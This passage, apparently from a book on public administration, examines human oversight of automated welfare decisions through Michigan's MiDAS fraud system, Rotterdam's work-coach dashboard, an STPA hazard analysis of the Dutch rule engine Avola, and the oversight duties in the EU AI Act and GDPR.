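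The last row of the table is the most useful for an agency that plans to keep an official in the process. Findings with staff involvement were wrong much less often, though these may also have been different kinds of cases, and the agency still overturned almost half of them. In 72 percent of those reversals, the problem was the agency's own practice of averaging, so extra time would have helped only if officials had been free to question it. In another 15 percent, the reviewers reached the claimant and learned something new, which an official with time for a phone call might have learned before the accusation.

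Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and announced $20.8 million in refunds two years later. Claimants brought a class action, but the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that only people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 could take part. In 2022 the court allowed them to seek damages for a violation of the state constitution, and the state agreed to pay $20 million (State of Michigan, 2022). *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a court approved the settlement, which covers about 3,000 people, in January 2024.

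A separate federal case against two of the agency's supervisors failed. By 2023 it concerned only four claimants, all of whom had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took their money. Most of the appeal judges held that the supervisors had not violated any clearly established law, but did not decide whether the forms were constitutional. Judge Batchelder would have let a jury decide whether the supervisors were liable. Claims against two contractors were still pending.

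### The moral crumple zone

Many of Michigan's fraud findings involved no caseworker who could be blamed. When an official does sign the decision, she may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person in a moral crumple zone takes the blame when an automated system she had little control over fails, which protects the system and its makers.

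One of Elish's examples is the Air France jet that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which automation had given them little chance to practise. Much of the public discussion focused on the serious mistakes they made.

Anna's name is on the painter's refusal letter. If a newspaper prints the letter after his eviction, readers will learn who she is, but not who chose last year's tax data as the measure of income. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that rules requiring human oversight can let agencies and vendors avoid accountability in this way. But an official who had the time, facts and power to correct a decision, and didn't bother to look, still deserves some of the blame.

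Fear of later blame can lead an official to confirm an automated refusal that she believes is probably wrong. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the refusal is wrong. Suppose also that confirming a wrong refusal would bring her 1 unit of blame, because she could point to the software, while overriding a correct one would bring 5 units, because the decision would be hers alone. The expected blame is then 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for confirming and 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for overriding, so confirming is safer for her. Overriding becomes safer only when she is more than 83 percent (5/6) sure that the refusal is wrong.

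The same fear can push a child-protection worker the other way. If she accepts a low risk score and the child is badly hurt, she may lose her career. Suppose that outcome carries 20 units of blame and a needless investigation carries 1. She is then safer overriding the score whenever she puts the chance of serious harm above about 5 percent (1/21). That may be a sensible threshold, since a missed case of abuse is far worse than an unnecessary visit. But if the two mistakes differ more in blame than in harm, she will sometimes override the score needlessly.

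Officials don't do this arithmetic, but the Polish clerks' fear of their supervisors fits the first example. Evidence for the second example comes mainly from cases that didn't involve software. After the death of a toddler known as Baby P became a national scandal in Britain in 2008, applications to take children into care in England rose by roughly a third within a year. Some of those children surely needed protection, so the increase doesn't show how many applications were needless.

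### The weekly list in Rotterdam

Managers can also change how officials work without changing any decision. In 2021 Rotterdam's welfare department introduced a data dashboard for twelve teams that help unemployed people find work. It shows each official, called a work coach, which people are in her caseload, when she last had contact with each of them and what information is missing, such as a CV or a plan of action. The dashboard doesn't score anyone, but team managers use its data to monitor the coaches.

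*The Digital Welfare State* (Kersing, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 work coaches, 8 team managers and 10 quality officers during the dashboard's introduction. Kersing distinguishes two ways coaches saw their job. "Client coaches" cared most about personal contact and helping each person thoroughly, while "caseload managers" liked to plan, keep an overview and help as many people as possible. Most coaches who had no part in introducing the dashboard were closer to client coaches.

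The dashboard favoured the caseload managers, because planning and prioritising the caseload increasingly became the coaches' job rather than the team managers'. The coaches also received a weekly list of missing data. Some said they used the first meeting with a new client to fill in the dashboard's fields, including ones that were no use for that client, partly to keep their names off the list. They got to know the person only at the second meeting. Others entered as little as possible to save time for conversations, and the data got worse as a result.

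Coaches said that dashboard-related administration now took 70 to 80 percent of their time. They had about 120 clients each, and considered 80 workable. If administration takes three quarters of a 36-hour week, nine hours remain for clients, or four and a half minutes each. Cutting the caseload to 80 would raise this to just under seven minutes. Halving the administration instead would raise it to more than eleven minutes, even with 120 clients.

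These are the coaches' own estimates from the first months of using a new tool, during the pandemic, when caseloads were unusually high. The administrative work may have taken less time once the data were complete. Kersing didn't establish whether clients noticed any difference.

### Why managers want targets

Managers in Rotterdam thought the dashboard would help coaches work more efficiently and so reduce their caseloads. Most of the client coaches struggled to name ways it improved the service, but they largely agreed that nobody gets forgotten now that they can filter for clients they haven't seen for more than three months.

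Coaches under pressure told Kersing that they first helped people who were ready for a job, or mostly paid attention to those who contacted them. Lipsky described the same kind of rationing, which puts shy clients at a disadvantage. Record-keeping has a considerable benefit here, because without it no manager would find out. The public knows about Michigan's unanswered calls and the Dutch benefit checks that took more than a year because somebody counted them. A deadline can also stop an official from leaving a file at the bottom of the pile because she dislikes the applicant.

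An official can meet a target without doing what her manager wanted. A coach who has to contact every client every three months can meet that target with two-minute phone calls. One of Rotterdam's team managers pointed out that the dashboard can record that a coach asked about education, but not whether the client "felt heard". A limit on waiting times is probably less harmful than a quota of closed files, because waiting time at least matters to the applicant. But an official short of time can still meet the limit by pressing "confirm", so the agency also has to check some decisions.

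### Before the staffing plan becomes final

An agency should budget time for disagreements before it promises any savings. In the office with 60 cases a day, 54 ordinary checks at 7 minutes each and 6 disagreements at 20 minutes each take 498 minutes, about 19 percent more than the planned 420. The same cases took 1,200 minutes before the software arrived, so with proper review the office still saves 58.5 percent of its time, compared with 65 percent under the plan.

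The office won't know these numbers until officials have worked with the software on real cases, so it should keep enough staff for a slower start and reduce the number later. The extra staff cost money, and the risk of having to pay compensation won't necessarily persuade a finance ministry to fund them. Michigan's refunds and settlement came to about $41 million, but the layoffs were expected to save $35 million a year. According to Batchelder, the agency's operating fund also grew by $152 million while the agency used MiDAS.

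Daily targets can adjust for how often officials disagree with the software. If a disagreement takes 20 minutes and an ordinary check takes 7, the office can count each disagreement as three cases. An official with a target of 60 cases and 6 disagreements would then need to complete 42 ordinary checks, for a total of 414 minutes of work. If the software suddenly gets worse and she disagrees more often, the number of cases she must check falls automatically, and her manager can see that something is wrong.

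The agency also needs a written rule that protects officials who depart from an output for a recorded reason. Anna shouldn't face discipline if a sensible colleague could have made the same decision with the same facts, even if the decision later proves wrong. The rule shouldn't cover favouritism or invented facts, because it would then have protected the housing staff in Boston. Managers should apply the same test when officials accept an output, since otherwise accepting remains the safer choice.

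Finally, officials should not have a target for agreeing with the system. If they had to agree in 95 percent of cases, someone who found 6 errors among her 60 cases could correct only 3. A minimum number of overrides would be just as bad, because an official who found no errors would have to invent some. Managers can still look at override rates. If Anna overrides 40 percent of her cases and her colleagues override 5 percent, her manager should talk to her, and may discover that she handles all the self-employed applicants.

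## Analysing hazards before launch: a worked example from a Dutch city

Anna's office could have discovered the painter's problem before it switched the software on. The office's choices about data, screen, powers and workload each looked reasonable on their own, and a developer testing the software has no reason to ask how many files a caseworker must close in a day.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which builds on Leveson's accident model, is a method for finding harmful combinations of such choices in advance. Researchers recently tried it on Avola, software that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits.

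### The four steps

The method's manual is by Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, and divides the work into four steps.

The first step is to name the losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss and that the organisation can control. At a nuclear plant, the release of radioactive material is a hazard because engineers can control it, unlike the wind that spreads it. At a benefits office, the hazard is refusing people because of outdated facts, since the office can't control whether a refused applicant has savings to live on.

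Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards. They warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the hazard should define what unsafe means. The analyst then turns each hazard into a constraint, such as "The office must not refuse anyone because of outdated facts". A second constraint states what the office must do if the first one fails: "If the office does refuse someone for this reason, it must detect the error and correct the decision before she falls behind with her rent."

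In the second step, the analyst draws the hierarchy of controllers, with arrows pointing down for control actions and up for feedback. A missing arrow can be a finding. If no arrow runs from refused applicants to the team that maintains the software, that team won't learn about wrong refusals.

The third step is to go through every control action and ask how it could cause a hazard. The four ways in which control can go wrong apply to managers as well as caseworkers, as these invented examples show:

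| How the action causes harm | A caseworker stops a benefit | A manager switches off a faulty rule |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Payments continue after the claimant finds a job, and she builds up a debt | The rule keeps refusing people who are entitled |
| Given when it does harm | She loses a benefit to which she is entitled | The rule was correct, and people now get too much |
| Given at the wrong time | The payment stops before she can reply to a letter | The rule goes off six months after the first complaint |
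| Wrong duration | The payment stays off after she has proved her case | The rule goes back on before anyone has fixed it |

For each unsafe action, the analyst records the controller, the circumstances and the resulting hazard. The circumstances are essential because stopping a benefit is often the right thing to do.

Leveson and Thomas want analysts to assume the worst case, so an unsafe action stays on the list even if a safeguard should catch it. Public bodies often treat such safeguards as a reason to rate risks as low. One entry in the Algorithm Register, where Dutch public bodies describe their software, calls the risks of a welfare tool "negligible", partly because staff can intervene. Another entry calls the risks small because the official may always deviate from the system's suggestion. In STPA, the official's intervention is also a control action that can fail in any of the four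 ways.

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why someone might take an unsafe action, or why a correct action might have no effect. For instance, a caseworker might correct an address that another agency's nightly update then overwrites. The analyst can derive further constraints from each scenario and use it as a test case.

### How the researchers studied Avola

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) is a study by Íñigo de Troya and three colleagues at Delft University of Technology. It doesn't name the city. Avola is a business rule engine, so staff can enter legal conditions as rules without writing code, and the software applies them to an applicant's data. Legal experts check the rules. Avola then advises the caseworker, who makes the decision. The city classes Avola as high-risk.

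Eight people took part. Four worked for the city, three of them on the governance of algorithms and one as the manager responsible for Avola. Two worked for the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between citizens and the city, and two for civil society organisations. No caseworkers, benefit applicants or developers took part.

The researchers interviewed the city's staff and drew a first map of the system from the city's algorithm register and internal documents. After a brainstorming session with the ombudsman and civil society staff, they held two three-hour mapping workshops, one for insiders and one for outsiders. Six of the eight participants attended, and each marked up a large paper copy of the map. The researchers combined the six maps and did the rest of the STPA themselves, because they thought the full method was too complex for a workshop.

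City staff added to the map the politicians who rely on risk assessments when they approve a system. Civil society staff wanted to know whether those assessments still applied to the current version of Avola. The ombudsman's staff added the least, and one of them said that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. That remark is a fair criticism of the method, which uses the same kind of arrow for a conversation about someone's life as for a data transfer.

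De Troya and colleagues published an extract from their analysis, which looks like this in simplified form:

| Loss | What makes it possible | Unsafe action | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone wrongly loses eligibility | The caseworker relies too much on Avola | She approves a wrong recommendation | Caseworker |
| The system's performance gets worse | Nobody learns from complaints as a group | Nobody requests a change, so the designer doesn't correct the model | Complaints |
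| The system's performance gets worse | The impact assessment gives no error figures | Civil society groups can't challenge Avola on technical grounds | Public pressure |
| Someone can't contest a decision | The public register has no clear audience | The citizen can't use the complaints procedure effectively | Complaints |
| Someone can't contest a decision | The register leaves out supporting documents | The ombudsman can't respond to a complaint | Ombudsman |

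The last three unsafe actions don't quite fit the manual's format, because they describe what someone is unable to do. An engineer would probably write "The ombudsman doesn't ask the city to correct a rule when the rule is wrong", and treat the missing documents as the reason.

### Four scenarios and one missing number

None of the four scenarios is a case that really happened. The researchers constructed them from things they had read or heard:

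| Scenario | What the researchers read or heard | What they constructed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | A member of the ombudsman's staff raised the problem of outdated registry data | A caseworker trusts Avola because it "implements the law", misses the error and refuses someone who is entitled |
| Complaints | Complaints go to the caseworker responsible for the case | Nobody looks at the complaints together, so the developer never hears of a recurring error |
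| Ombudsman | The impact assessment mentions "legal tests" but doesn't describe them | The ombudsman can't find out how Avola applies the law and can't help the citizen |
| Public pressure | The register states only that the city has carried out its assessments | Campaigners or the ombudsman go to court but have no evidence that Avola makes errors |

The last three scenarios determine how long the first one can continue. A caseworker who misses an error harms one person, but the same error can harm everyone in a similar position if complaints, the ombudsman and the courts all fail to expose it.

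The study's most important finding came from the city's human-rights impact assessment of Avola, which recorded that nobody tracked error metrics. Asked about these metrics, city staff had written that errors did happen, but that this was "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". They could hardly know that without counting errors. If a city handles 5,000 applications a year and wrongly refuses just 1 percent of them, 50 people go without money they are entitled to.

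A city employee's account suggests that the people who filled in the assessment lacked the expertise or time to do it properly. The researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's fundamental rights. They also note that the supplier may test the software thoroughly even if the city's assessment doesn't mention it.

A new version of the assessment form, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (2026), tells teams to record their answers and main considerations for each question. The responsible official or politician then decides whether to accept the remaining risks, but has little basis for that decision if the team has written only that errors are marginal.

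Other users of Avola are similarly confident. In a June 2025 entry in the Algorithm Register, *Assess assistance application*, the local government in the Leiden region writes that incorrect information is the only possible cause of wrong advice. This overlooks the possibility that the rules misstate the law, as they did in the Dutch student grant system, or aren't updated when the law changes. But the local government does acknowledge that wrong information could mislead an employee into refusing a benefit, which is the researchers' first scenario.

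### A partner who has moved out

The following example derives detailed design constraints from this scenario, which the study does not do. The example's people, figures and constraints are invented and are not findings about Avola.

Suppose Anna now works with Avola, and a woman called Leyla applies for social assistance in June. Leyla's partner moved out in March but never registered his new address, so the population register still lists him at her address. Avola counts his wages as part of her household's income and recommends refusal. Leyla has written "living alone since March" on her application. But Anna has seen hundreds of correct recommendations from Avola and trusts an official register more than an applicant, so she refuses the application.

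The unsafe action is refusing a benefit when the register still lists a partner who has left. Anna, the caseworker, could make this mistake because of the data, the screen, her powers or her workload, so the analyst needs a constraint for each cause.

Avola must not advise a refusal if the decisive register entry contradicts the applicant's statement and nobody has checked which is right. Rejecting all old entries would be simpler, but it would also exclude those that are still correct. The rule about contradictions works only if the application form asks who lives in the home, and it won't help an applicant who misunderstands the question. A Dutch municipality's policy rules, published on the government's website for official notices (Officiële Bekendmakingen, 2025), also require data to be checked. When someone reapplies for welfare, the municipality may reuse their earlier data if nothing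 has changed, but it must verify that the data are correct and up to date.

Anna's screen must show the contradiction and whether it affects the result. It could display "Register: partner lives here. Applicant: moved out in March. Without his income: eligible." According to the Leiden entry, Avola's report already shows which data were decisive, so developers would have to add the applicant's statement and the second calculation. If Leyla's own wages were above the limit, the second calculation would also give a refusal, and Anna would know she didn't need to investigate the partner.

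**Power.** Anna must be able to set the register entry aside for this application if she has evidence, such as the partner's new lease. Otherwise Leyla's benefit depends on whether her former partner registers his new address. Anna should also be able to pay an advance while Leyla looks for evidence. Some applicants will falsely claim that a partner has left, so the city can't accept every statement unchecked.

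The staffing plan must include time for these checks. If the office receives 200 applications a week and a check takes 20 minutes, checking every application would take about 67 hours of staff time a week.

| Which files Anna's office checks | Files a week | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| All with a register entry more than a year old | 140 | about 47 hours |
| All with a contradiction | 30 | 10 hours |
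| Those where the contradiction changes the result | 18 | 6 hours |

The first rule would take more than one full-time official, and most of the checks would only confirm that people still live where they lived last year. The second calculation on the screen saves four hours a week compared with checking every contradiction. An analyst who considered the data rule without the other constraints could easily choose the first option, and the office would probably stop checking within a month.

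The analyst also has to assume that Anna sometimes refuses someone wrongly despite all this. The refusal letter should therefore state the decisive fact: "The population register lists your partner at your address." Leyla would then know what to dispute. Someone at the office should group successful objections by decisive fact. If five in a month concerned former partners, the manager responsible for Avola would have a reason to request a change, which would deal with part of the complaints scenario.

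Before launch, the office can give caseworkers a few made-up files like Leyla's, mixed in with ordinary ones. If the caseworkers still refuse those applications, the office learns that the constraints aren't working before any real applicant loses money.

### When several organisations use the same data

Anna can correct the decision about Leyla's social assistance, but other organisations may still rely on the wrong register entry. *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare* (Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe, 2025) analyses risks of this kind at two Dutch agencies. UWV handles unemployment and disability benefits, and SVB handles state pensions and child benefit. The agencies exchange data with each other, municipalities and other bodies through a network called SUWInet.

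The researchers used documents and expert interviews. They first worked out what each organisation wanted and what power it had, then carried out an STPA with six losses and three hazards. The hazards were flawed logic in the algorithms, flawed information, and citizens' misunderstanding of the role of algorithms in their benefits.

In the scenario about flawed information, one organisation uses data that another collected for a different purpose, perhaps with a different definition. The data may also be out of date, and a change in one database can automatically affect decisions elsewhere. Employees at a single agency can't solve this because they don't control the source. At the time of the study, the Dutch supervisor coordinating oversight of algorithms had no formal power to impose a solution either.

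Segeren and colleagues left specific constraints out of their article, partly because these were hard to formulate for such a broad system. The master's thesis behind it, *Governing Algorithmic Systems in the Social Domain* (Segeren, 2024), proposes that organisations that regularly share data should have common definitions, know how the others collected the data, and be able to trace decisions made with it. These are sensible aims, but they are too general for a tester to tell whether a particular screen or data link is good enough. A constraint such as "A caseworker can set aside a register entry for one application" is easy to test because it concerns one decision in one office. An agency could use a broad analysis to find out which organisations it has to talk to, then a narrow one for each important decision.

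Segeren also describes how an agency's monitoring can overlook the same situations as its software. If the people who write the rules don't understand applicants' lives well enough, they may also choose performance indicators that miss the resulting errors. If nobody thought of partners who leave without registering, the indicators might measure how quickly the office decides and how often it follows the rules, and Leyla's refusal would count as a success on both. Segeren recommends consulting citizens' representatives after launch as well as during development, and looking at complaints that don't fit any indicator.

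### What Dutch professionals worry about

An agency may know about many of these problems but have no method for dealing with them. For *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024) interviewed twelve professionals from ten Dutch public organisations. Some built or managed machine-learning systems, and others supervised their use.

The interviewees worried about complicated organisations, a weak safety culture, lack of knowledge, poor data and algorithms, and the complexity of the systems. In one interview, two of them described a real case of the kind of misunderstanding in Segeren's scenario. A citizen kept suffering from wrong decisions, and when all the organisations involved finally met, they discovered that the one receiving the data understood it differently from the one supplying it.

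Delfos and colleagues found that four ideas from system safety were missing or underemphasised in these accounts:

- explicit statements of which accidents the organisation must prevent
- organisational and social causes as a regular part of system design
- a full control structure that specifies what each level requires of the level below
- the tendency of systems to become riskier over time as people cut costs or forget why a safeguard exists

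The second of these is partly a matter of degree, since the interviewees did mention causes outside the technology. But they treated biased data, for example, as something to fix in the software, although the bias had often arisen earlier, in how officials collected the data.

The study gives only weak evidence about what these professionals know. The researchers asked broadly about risks and ways to reduce them, so an interviewee could have had a clear safety goal without mentioning it. They also began their analysis with categories from system safety, so it isn't surprising that the answers fitted the theory. The interviews do show which problems came to mind first.

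Several interviewees also criticised checklists, and one said that they make people "stop thinking" about safety. STPA could have the same effect if a city treats its tables as one more form to complete. The Avola assessment included a good question about errors, but the city's completed form contained no usable answer.

### What it takes, and what nobody has shown

STPA requires skilled people. Thomas (2024), who co-wrote the manual, says in the tutorial *STPA Scenarios New Approach* that newcomers need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. In the Avola study, university specialists did most of the analysis for a city that had struggled to complete its existing impact assessment. A small municipality would probably have to hire someone or share an analyst with its neighbours. Sharing makes sense for Avola because several municipalities use it and could reuse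 much of the analysis, though each would have to check its own staffing and procedures.

People may also disagree about which losses to include. The published extract from the Avola analysis includes wrongful refusal but not wrongful payment. A councillor worried about fraud would want to add wrongful payment, and might then object to Anna's power to set aside a register entry. Segeren and colleagues list both kinds of error, but the method can't be used to decide how to weigh them. They note that Dutch political priorities shifted from efficiency and fighting fraud in the early 2010s to more careful treatment of citizens after the childcare benefits scandal, and have recently moved back towards efficiency. An analysis from one period may therefore rest on priorities that a later council doesn't share.

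We don't know whether STPA reduces harm in welfare offices, because no trial has compared offices that used it with similar offices that didn't. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes the others found and many more, at lower cost. But those comparisons concern engineering, the claim comes from the method's developers, and Leveson has since acknowledged that few scientific comparisons exist with one of the main alternatives. The Avola study compared its findings only with the little that the public register revealed. A researcher who had spent three hours asking caseworkers what usually goes wrong might have done as well or better. Avola was also already in use, so the study couldn't show whether an analysis before launch would have changed its design.

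A city can still try the method on one decision without proof that it reduces harms. It could start with refusals, because a wrongly refused applicant may never come back to complain. The city should invite the people who were missing from the Avola workshops: a caseworker who knows how long a check takes, someone who has applied for the benefit, and a developer who can explain what the software does with an outdated address. The group should meet again whenever the law, a data source or the number of staff changes.

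## Legal duties of suppliers and public bodies

No law requires Anna's city to use STPA, but European data protection law already limits how far the city may leave decisions to software. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will also regulate how suppliers build many such systems and whom agencies assign to oversee them.

The Act calls the firm that builds a system the *provider* and the agency that uses it the *deployer*. Broadly, the provider is responsible for the system's design and the deployer is responsible for how it is used. The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that an agency can also become the provider, for instance if it puts its own name on a system or uses a general tool for a high-risk purpose.

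From December 2027, when another organisation turns a supplier's product into a high-risk system, the original supplier will have to help by handing over technical documents, disclosing known weaknesses and giving access for tests. The supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A city that used an ordinary chatbot to assess benefit claims could therefore take on all the duties of a supplier without any right to the original supplier's help.

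### Which software the AI Act covers

The duties on human oversight apply to high-risk systems. These include AI that evaluates whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) covers at length. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the draft treats human involvement as irrelevant to the classification, so a city can't avoid the label by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) noted in May that guidance on the duties themselves was still to come.

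A bigger gap is that the Act covers only AI, although a wrong refusal costs an applicant the same amount in rent whatever technique the software uses. The Act's preamble excludes programs that merely execute rules written by people. The software that refused the painter compares last year's income with a limit, so it probably falls outside the Act, and Robodebt's averaging formula probably would have too. Some rule engines are harder to classify.

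Other laws apply to both kinds of software. Dutch administrative law, for example, requires an authority to gather the relevant facts before it makes a decision and to give reasons for the decision afterwards. The painter could rely on those duties in an appeal if he knew about them.

### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the EU postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors weren't ready. The new dates are in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

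| High-risk system for a public authority | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| New design, first sold or used on or after 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Older design that changes significantly after that date | The change |
| Older design without significant changes | 2 August 2030 |

The age of a system depends on when the supplier first sold that model, so a city could buy an old design in 2028 and still have until August 2030 to comply. The rule means agencies do not have to replace working systems immediately, but it may also discourage improvements. A redesign that gave caseworkers a useful screen might count as a significant change and make the duties apply sooner.

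Suppliers and agencies have had a related duty since February 2025 to address their staff's "AI literacy", meaning their ability to use AI sensibly. The July amendments weakened this duty. An agency must now take measures to support this literacy, but it doesn't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### What the supplier must build in

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The supplier can build safeguards into the software or specify measures for the agency to carry out. The duties match the four conditions for control unevenly:

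| Condition | What the supplier must make possible | What the article leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Oversight that reduces risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Which mistake is worse in a particular service |
| Action | Disregarding, overriding or reversing an output, and stopping the system | Changing the default that produced it |
| Observation | Monitoring the system and interpreting its output | Seeing the applicant's current circumstances |
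| Process model | Understanding what the system can and can't do, and being aware of automation bias | How well anyone has to understand it |

The list sets a higher standard than many agencies currently meet. It would rule out a high-risk version of Anna's screen on which nobody could reverse a refusal. However, the supplier must make these things possible only "as appropriate and proportionate", and must build measures into the software only "when technically feasible". A supplier could dispute what those words require for a rent benefit.

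The same article is much more definite about systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before an agency acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work. An inspector can check whether two people confirmed a match far more easily than whether someone was "enabled" to understand a model.

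### Whom the agency must assign

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the agency's duties. The agency must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think that normal use poses a serious risk, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Other laws may require longer. Six months would be too short for cases like those in Australia, where people had to reconstruct events from three years earlier.

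These duties are partly a response to an early criticism. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022), a study of public services, objected that the draft put little emphasis on overseers' responsibilities. "Authority" is probably the most useful word in the final text. If a city assigns oversight to Anna and then forbids her to depart from the software, she seems to lack the necessary authority.

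But the city doesn't have to assign oversight to Anna. It could assign it to two well-trained specialists at headquarters with full power to override, and leave the caseworkers with their two buttons. The specialists might be good at spotting patterns across thousands of cases, but they would help the painter only if someone sent them his file.

The city could also assign oversight to Anna and give her seven minutes per case. Article 26 leaves the agency free to organise its own resources and sets no minimum time for a review. A court might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time, but until one does, a city can train its caseworkers and authorise them to override the system, yet schedule their work on the assumption that they won't.

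The agency must also ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, but only to the extent that it controls them. When the tax authority supplies the income figure, the city can say that it doesn't control the source. Even if an inspector finds a violation, the agency may not be fined, because each member state decides to what extent fines apply to its own public bodies.

### When a score is already a decision

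Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, whether by AI or a simple program, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

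Agencies used to argue that their decisions weren't solely automated because an official signed each one. A ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU in December 2023 made this argument riskier. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA wouldn't tell her in detail how it had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

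The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the applicant would then have to ask the bank to explain a calculation it didn't know.

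The ruling concerned two private companies, and courts have yet to settle how far it applies within public bodies. Its reasoning fits public bodies fairly well. In the early statistics, Polish clerks changed the computer's profile in fewer than one case in a hundred, so a court might well conclude that the profile was the decision. But the court would also need to know what the clerks did before accepting the profile.

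An agency that loses this argument can either make the official's review genuine or rely on a law that authorises automated decisions. Dutch law already authorises them for some public tasks, provided the decision doesn't rest on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Article 22 therefore protects the painter against a token review, but it doesn't guarantee him a caseworker with discretion.

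### Twelve assumptions about human oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, examined why such reviews are often empty. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) rejects twelve common assumptions:

| Subject | Assumptions that the EDPS rejects |
|---|---|
| The technology | It will meet only the conditions it was designed for; it will hand unusual cases to a person |
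| People and technology together | Automation doesn't influence judgment; a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it; the operator has authority to decide; a person and a machine do better together; the operator has the tools to override; explanations improve oversight; oversight can make up for a poor system |
| The operator | She knows what to do; she is able to do it; she wants to reduce the risks |

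In an experiment with 220 clinicians, those who received a wrong treatment recommendation with a simple explanation chose the right antidepressant significantly less often. The EU's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending and found that they were no more likely to follow a system designed to be fair than one that wasn't. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so giving them more power to override the system would not necessarily help applicants.

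The use of a tool called HART by police in Durham, in north-east England, resembles the SCHUFA case. The tool rated suspects' risk of reoffending, and observers worried that officers relied on it too much when deciding whether to charge someone or offer rehabilitation. Where staff depend heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants agencies to presume that the system makes the decisions and to organise oversight accordingly. This is a sensible precaution for an agency that doesn't yet know how its staff will behave, but it isn't a legal rule, because the EDPS expressly offers no interpretation of the law.

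The proposed measures include decent working conditions, enough time for each review, protection from reprisals and training with examples of the system's mistakes. The EDPS also recommends outside audits and a way for applicants to report errors. Another proposal is the four-eyes principle, under which a second official either checks the first official's decision or assesses the case without knowing what the first official decided.

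The second version is usually safer. Suppose each official misses 40 percent of wrong refusals. If they judge independently, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of them. If the second official always agrees with the first, the office pays for two people and still misses 40 percent. Real results will probably lie in between, especially if both officials see the software's answer first.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) doesn't rank the measures it recommends or estimate their cost, so a small municipality will struggle to decide which to adopt first. It also recommends displaying confidence scores, but these can lead a caseworker to trust a figure based on outdated income data.

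### What the operator's answer can change

Lawyers would find it easier to assess whether oversight is "meaningful" if they could describe exactly what a person contributes. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes this contribution using the *oracle machine*, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source, in this case the operator, and continue with the answer. A question is a *real query* if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results.

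Let x be the applicant's file, and let f stand for how the operator answers questions. The three main arrangements are:

| Arrangement | Real queries | How the result arises | Example in Anna's office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The program calculates g(x), and the operator can only let it finish or stop it | She can block a refusal but not replace it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The program prepares h(x), and the operator's answer f(h(x)) is the result | She sees a recommendation and chooses "approve" or "refuse" |
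| Involved interaction | Several, with no fixed limit | Each answer affects the next calculation and the next question | The software asks whether his income has changed, recalculates and asks for evidence |

Chiodo and colleagues think that trivial monitoring can't satisfy laws that require meaningful or effective oversight. They note that European guidance currently accepts endpoint action, and they want the law to encourage involved interaction. In their view, SCHUFA's arrangement looked like endpoint action but had reverted to trivial monitoring, because the people who received the scores deferred to those scores.

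The classification helps auditors find buttons that do nothing. They can check which results remain possible after each answer, and in the painter's case approval isn't one of them. But the number of questions that can affect the result is a poor measure of an official's power. Australian home-care assessors answer many questions that affect a person's funding level, but the Ombudsman found that they have no authority to replace the result. Their fixed questionnaire falls between the categories, though it is closer to involved interaction than to endpoint action. Chiodo and colleagues caution that a long series of questions can hide superficial involvement.

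They also claim that designers face an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a result and assigning responsibility for it. With endpoint action, the software does all its work in one opaque step, and the operator then approves or rejects the result. It is easy to tell who approved the result but hard to tell why the software recommended it. With involved interaction, the questions and answers break the process into smaller pieces, so more of it is visible, but it is harder to tell which answer or piece of software caused any harm.

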